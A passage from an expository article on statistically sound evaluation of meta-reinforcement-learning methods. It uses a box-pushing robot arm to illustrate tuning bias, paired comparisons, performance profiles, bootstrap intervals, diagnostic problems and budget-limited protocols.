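The network without a memory is the most important baseline here. If it scores as well as the recurrent controller, the controller has learned a push that suits most boxes, so it does not need to adapt. Fine-tuning will hardly change a policy within ten pushes, so the paper should also report how many pushes fine-tuning needs to reach the controller's score. Random pushes and the fully informed controller give readers a low and a high score for comparison. Patterson and colleagues recommend such reference points because a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without them.

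Developers know their own method best and tend to tune it longest, and this alone can make it look better than the alternatives. Suppose two methods are equally good under every setting, and each setting's estimated score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 50 settings will then look about 0.11 better than it is, and the best of five about 0.06. A developer who tries 50 settings for the new method and five for the old one will see a false improvement of about 0.05. Developers should therefore try the same number of settings for both methods and rerun the chosen settings with fresh seeds. Fresh seeds remove the optimistic bias from the final score, although the chosen setting may still not be the best.

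Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison between SAC and an older algorithm, DDPG, on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with 30 runs instead of five. SAC reached its published average only when they added 10,000 steps of random exploration at the start, which appeared in the published code but not in the paper. When they tuned DDPG and left out this exploration for both algorithms, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. More recently, *CRAX* reported that changing one general setting of the underlying PPO algorithm raised the rewards of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had outperformed them.

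An experiment can also measure how much a method depends on tuning. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) compared versions of SAC over a random sample of hyperparameter settings, using about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. A method that works only with a few settings does badly in such a test, as it would for most users. They centred the sample on settings tuned for standard SAC, so the improvements they found in other versions are unlikely to come from favourable tuning. Few meta-RL groups have enough compute for this, but it is the fairest comparison when training runs are short.

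All methods should attempt the same test tasks, because a hard task tends to be hard for everyone. If two methods' scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across tasks, the difference on a single task has a variance of

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between two traffic-sign classifiers. At that correlation, a paired comparison needs only about a third as many tasks as an unpaired one for the same precision. Pairing by random seed is less dependable. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives every variant the same 50 seeds and averages the 50 differences, and Patterson and colleagues recommend this approach. But when Agarwal and colleagues trained an Atari algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds, the correlation was small because graphics processors add their own randomness.

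### Summarising scores without hiding failures

Suppose the developers train three controllers and test each on the same four boxes. This is far too little data for a real study, but enough to show how the common summaries work.

| Box | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
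| Average | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.575 | 0.65 |

The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for benchmarks with many tasks, is the average of the scores that remain after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. Here, that means dropping 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the bottom and 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 from the top. The remaining six scores average 0.73. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

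However, the three low scores are the only results for box D, so the interquartile mean would be the same if the controllers had never moved that box. Patterson and colleagues think the measure makes sense across a collection such as Atari, where a few games are trivial or nearly impossible, but they object to using it to discard catastrophic runs. The ordinary mean of 0.65 is the right estimate of expected performance on new tasks. The interquartile mean estimates a different quantity, and the bounds for held-out tasks do not apply to it.

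A performance profile keeps all the scores. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of scores above that threshold:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$. In the example, $\hat F(0.5)=9/12=75\%$ and $\hat F(0.75)=6/12=50\%$. The curve is flat between 0.3 and 0.6, so the controllers either do fairly well or fail. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the area under the curve equals the mean. If one method's curve is above another's at every threshold, it is better by any reasonable summary. If the curves cross, the choice depends on whether the user cares more about avoiding failures or about high scores.

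Bootstrap intervals measure uncertainty by resampling the results. To see how much the mean depends on the training run, one draws three runs from the table at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. For example, drawing run 2 twice and run 3 once gives 0.69. After many repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these averages.

Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified version that resamples runs separately for each task. This suits Atari, where each game has its own agents. In meta-RL the same controller attempts every box, and run 2 is better than the others on all four. Resampling each box separately mixes scores from different controllers and makes the interval too narrow, so the developers should resample whole columns, one per controller. They can measure the uncertainty from the choice of tasks by resampling whole rows.

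| What the bootstrap resamples | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| Runs, separately for each box | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Whole controllers | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| Boxes | 0.35 to 0.85 |

Even the wider intervals are too narrow with so little data. The interval for whole controllers runs from the worst run to the best. Three random runs all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

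### Why tasks and seeds need separate intervals

The interval for boxes is about three times as wide as the one for controllers. More training runs would not narrow it, and more boxes would not show whether the next training run will succeed. From a single combined interval, readers could not tell whether the study has too few training runs or too few boxes. Someone buying one finished controller needs to know how its score varies between boxes, while someone adopting the training method needs both intervals.

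Many papers report only the variation between seeds. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, three runs of one model with different seeds gave scores with a standard deviation below 0.5 points. Every run used the same test items, so that figure leaves out the choice of items, which the paper identifies as the largest source of uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, Agarwal and colleagues found much wider confidence intervals on Atari when they resampled games as well as runs.

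An average over tasks may also be a poor guide to any one task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed benchmarks for AI agents and found that scores varied more because particular models suited particular tasks than because some models were better overall. Papers should therefore publish the score of every run on every task, which also lets other researchers calculate their own summaries.

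### Adaptation curves, failures and the experimental record

The developers should plot the score for each push, averaged over the test boxes, because an average over all ten pushes can't show whether the controller learns. A curve that starts high and stays flat indicates a robust policy, while one that rises from a low start indicates adaptation. Hoppmann and Scholz define adaptation speed as the slope of such a curve. They distinguish it from sample efficiency, which is how much data an agent needs, regardless of how many updates it makes. When episodes can differ in length, the horizontal axis should show steps instead of episodes. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and then looks like a fast learner when its performance is plotted by episode. The paper should also state how many episodes each agent was given to adapt before the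 test.

Failed runs and impossible tasks should stay in the results. *Vintix* reports a score of 0 for a held-out task whose observation and action sizes its network cannot process, instead of leaving the task out. Patterson and colleagues object to discarding a run that diverges and using another seed in its place, because divergence is a property of the algorithm.

The paper should also give the exact version of the benchmark and its settings, since the change to Meta-World's rewards went unnoticed for years. Even a time limit can affect the results. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, a popular software package began ending episodes after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with several limits and found that its scores were much higher and varied much less with the 200-step limit. The paper should also report the computing time and the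 number of settings tried for each method, so that readers can judge whether the baselines received equal effort.

### Tests that connect the experiment to theory

Patterson and colleagues recommend starting with a diagnostic problem small enough for the experimenter to know what should happen. In meta-RL, this can be a problem whose Bayes-optimal policy is computable. Suppose the box has low, medium or high friction with equal probability, and the correct push is gentle, medium or strong respectively. The arm gets three pushes and earns one point for each hit. If it pushes too hard, the box falls off the table and the trial ends. If it pushes too gently, the distance the box travels reveals the friction.

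A gentle first push never knocks the box off. It hits the mark with probability 1/3, and the two later pushes always hit, so the expected total is $\tfrac13+1+1\approx2.33$. No policy can do better, because no first push has more than a 1/3 chance of hitting. A medium first push averages 1.67 and a strong one averages 1. Thompson sampling starts with each of the three equally often, so it averages 1.67. An agent that repeats the same push averages 1, and one that knows the friction scores 3. A trained controller that averages 2.3 has learned to explore safely, but one that averages 1.7 may only be guessing and correcting itself.

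With noisy pushes, a program can work backwards from the last push. If $b$ is the belief about the friction, the best expected total from push $t$ onwards is

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\big[r(o)+V_{t+1}(b')\big],$$

where $o$ is the distance the box travels, $r(o)$ is the point earned, if any, and $b'$ is the belief after seeing $o$. With three pushes to choose from and four possible distances, five pushes produce about 249,000 histories, which a laptop can handle easily.

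The developers can also vary the number of training boxes, for example from 10 to 1,000, while keeping the total number of training steps fixed. Each training run should get its own random set of boxes. Otherwise the result of one lucky set of ten could be mistaken for an effect of the number of boxes. For the robot's two-parameter tasks, the density-estimation bound of Rimon and colleagues halves only when the number of tasks rises about 16-fold. The experiment shows how much faster the actual gap closes, and whether 300 boxes were enough.

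To test robustness, the developers should move the tasks away from the training distribution in measured steps. *Vintix* does this with simulated robots by raising the viscosity of their surroundings from 0 to 0.05 and 0.1 and changing gravity by 10% in either direction. For the boxes, the developers could shift the friction range upwards by 10%, 20% and 40% of its width. This gives total variation distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and a fixed controller's average score can't fall by more than these amounts. But most boxes in the smaller shifts still fall within the old range. To find where the controller starts to fail, the developers also need boxes at set distances beyond that range, where no such limit applies.

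The developers should then state which theorems cover their experiment. The simulated test boxes are independent and scores are bounded, so the margin for held-out tasks is valid in simulation. The experiment meets only some of the density-estimation theorem's conditions. The tasks have known coordinates in a bounded space, but their density jumps to zero at the edges of the ranges and nobody knows whether training found the optimal policy, so the developers could cite this theorem as motivation but not as a guarantee.

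### What the robot's results would justify

Suppose the developers follow this protocol and get the results in the table.

| Result | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed controller averages 0.86 on 1,000 new simulated boxes | With 95% confidence, it averages at least 0.82 on the stated distribution | Whether a retrained controller would match it |
| The average scores of 20 training runs range from 0.79 to 0.88 | The next run has about a 5% chance of scoring below 0.79 | Whether the method is as reliable on other tasks |
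| The controllers beat tuned networks without a memory by 0.21, and the intervals over tasks and over runs both exclude zero | Memory helps on these boxes with this amount of training | Whether it helps other robots |
| Hits rise from 35% on the first push to 95% on the fourth | The controller adapts within about three pushes | Whether it could learn a different skill |
| It averages 2.3 on the three-push problem | It explores almost optimally there | How close it is to optimal on the full problem |
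| Scores level off at 300 training boxes | More boxes of this kind would probably not help this network | Whether a larger network would benefit |
| The score is 0.80 for friction slightly above the training range and 0.50 further out | It tolerates a small increase in friction | Its tolerance of other changes, such as a worn motor |
| It averages 0.78 on 50 random real boxes | With 95% confidence, it averages at least 0.61 on real boxes from the same source | Why it does worse than in simulation |

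Only the last test gives the developers a statistical basis for a claim about the real arm, because the other results all come from simulation. The limit of 0.61 is cautious because it is calculated without assuming anything about how scores vary. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 between real trials, an ordinary t-interval runs from 0.74 to 0.82. This excludes the simulated average of 0.86, so the drop is probably real. The t-interval requires the average of 50 scores to be roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable unless rare boxes cause complete failure.

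### Overfitted benchmarks and small budgets

A sceptic could object that careful statistics are wasted on a benchmark that the whole field has overfitted. According to Patterson and colleagues, this overfitting happens because reviewers demand improvements on the same environments and researchers add small tricks until their scores improve.

When papers reuse the same few test tasks, some methods will do well on them by chance. A task generator avoids this by drawing new test tasks for every paper.

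Testing on fresh tasks from the same generator does not help if the methods suit only that generator. Patterson and colleagues would use familiar benchmarks to check that nothing is broken, and diagnostic problems to show why a method works. Testing on a second task distribution that the developers did not use while designing the method would be a further safeguard.

The more serious objection is the amount of computing required. Tuning three methods with 20 settings and three seeds each takes 180 training runs, and ten final runs of each method add 30. Testing five different numbers of training tasks with ten seeds each adds another 50. A large system cannot be trained that many times. Patterson and colleagues answer that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should study a different question, and that the same applies to computing. A group can use a smaller environment, compare fewer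 methods or present its work as a demonstration. It can also stop claiming small gains, which take too many seeds to establish.

Much of the protocol is cheap, because testing costs far less than training. If the robot's training takes 100 million steps and each push takes 50, a test on 1,000 boxes adds half a percent. A group with a small budget could work through the parts in this order:

1. Record the claim, the task distribution, the split, the software versions and the computing time. This costs almost nothing, and the other results are hard to interpret without it.
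2. Test on many new tasks and publish the score for each task, the performance profile and the adaptation curve.
3. Tune and re-run the one baseline most likely to explain the result, which for the robot is the network without a memory. This comes before extra seeds because a badly tuned baseline biases every seed in the same direction.
4. Train the new method and that baseline at least ten times each.
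5. Add a small problem with a known optimum, and test tasks outside the training range. Both are cheap, but they support additional claims rather than the main one.
6. Vary the number of training tasks, starting with two sizes.
7. Search widely over settings for every method, if any budget remains.
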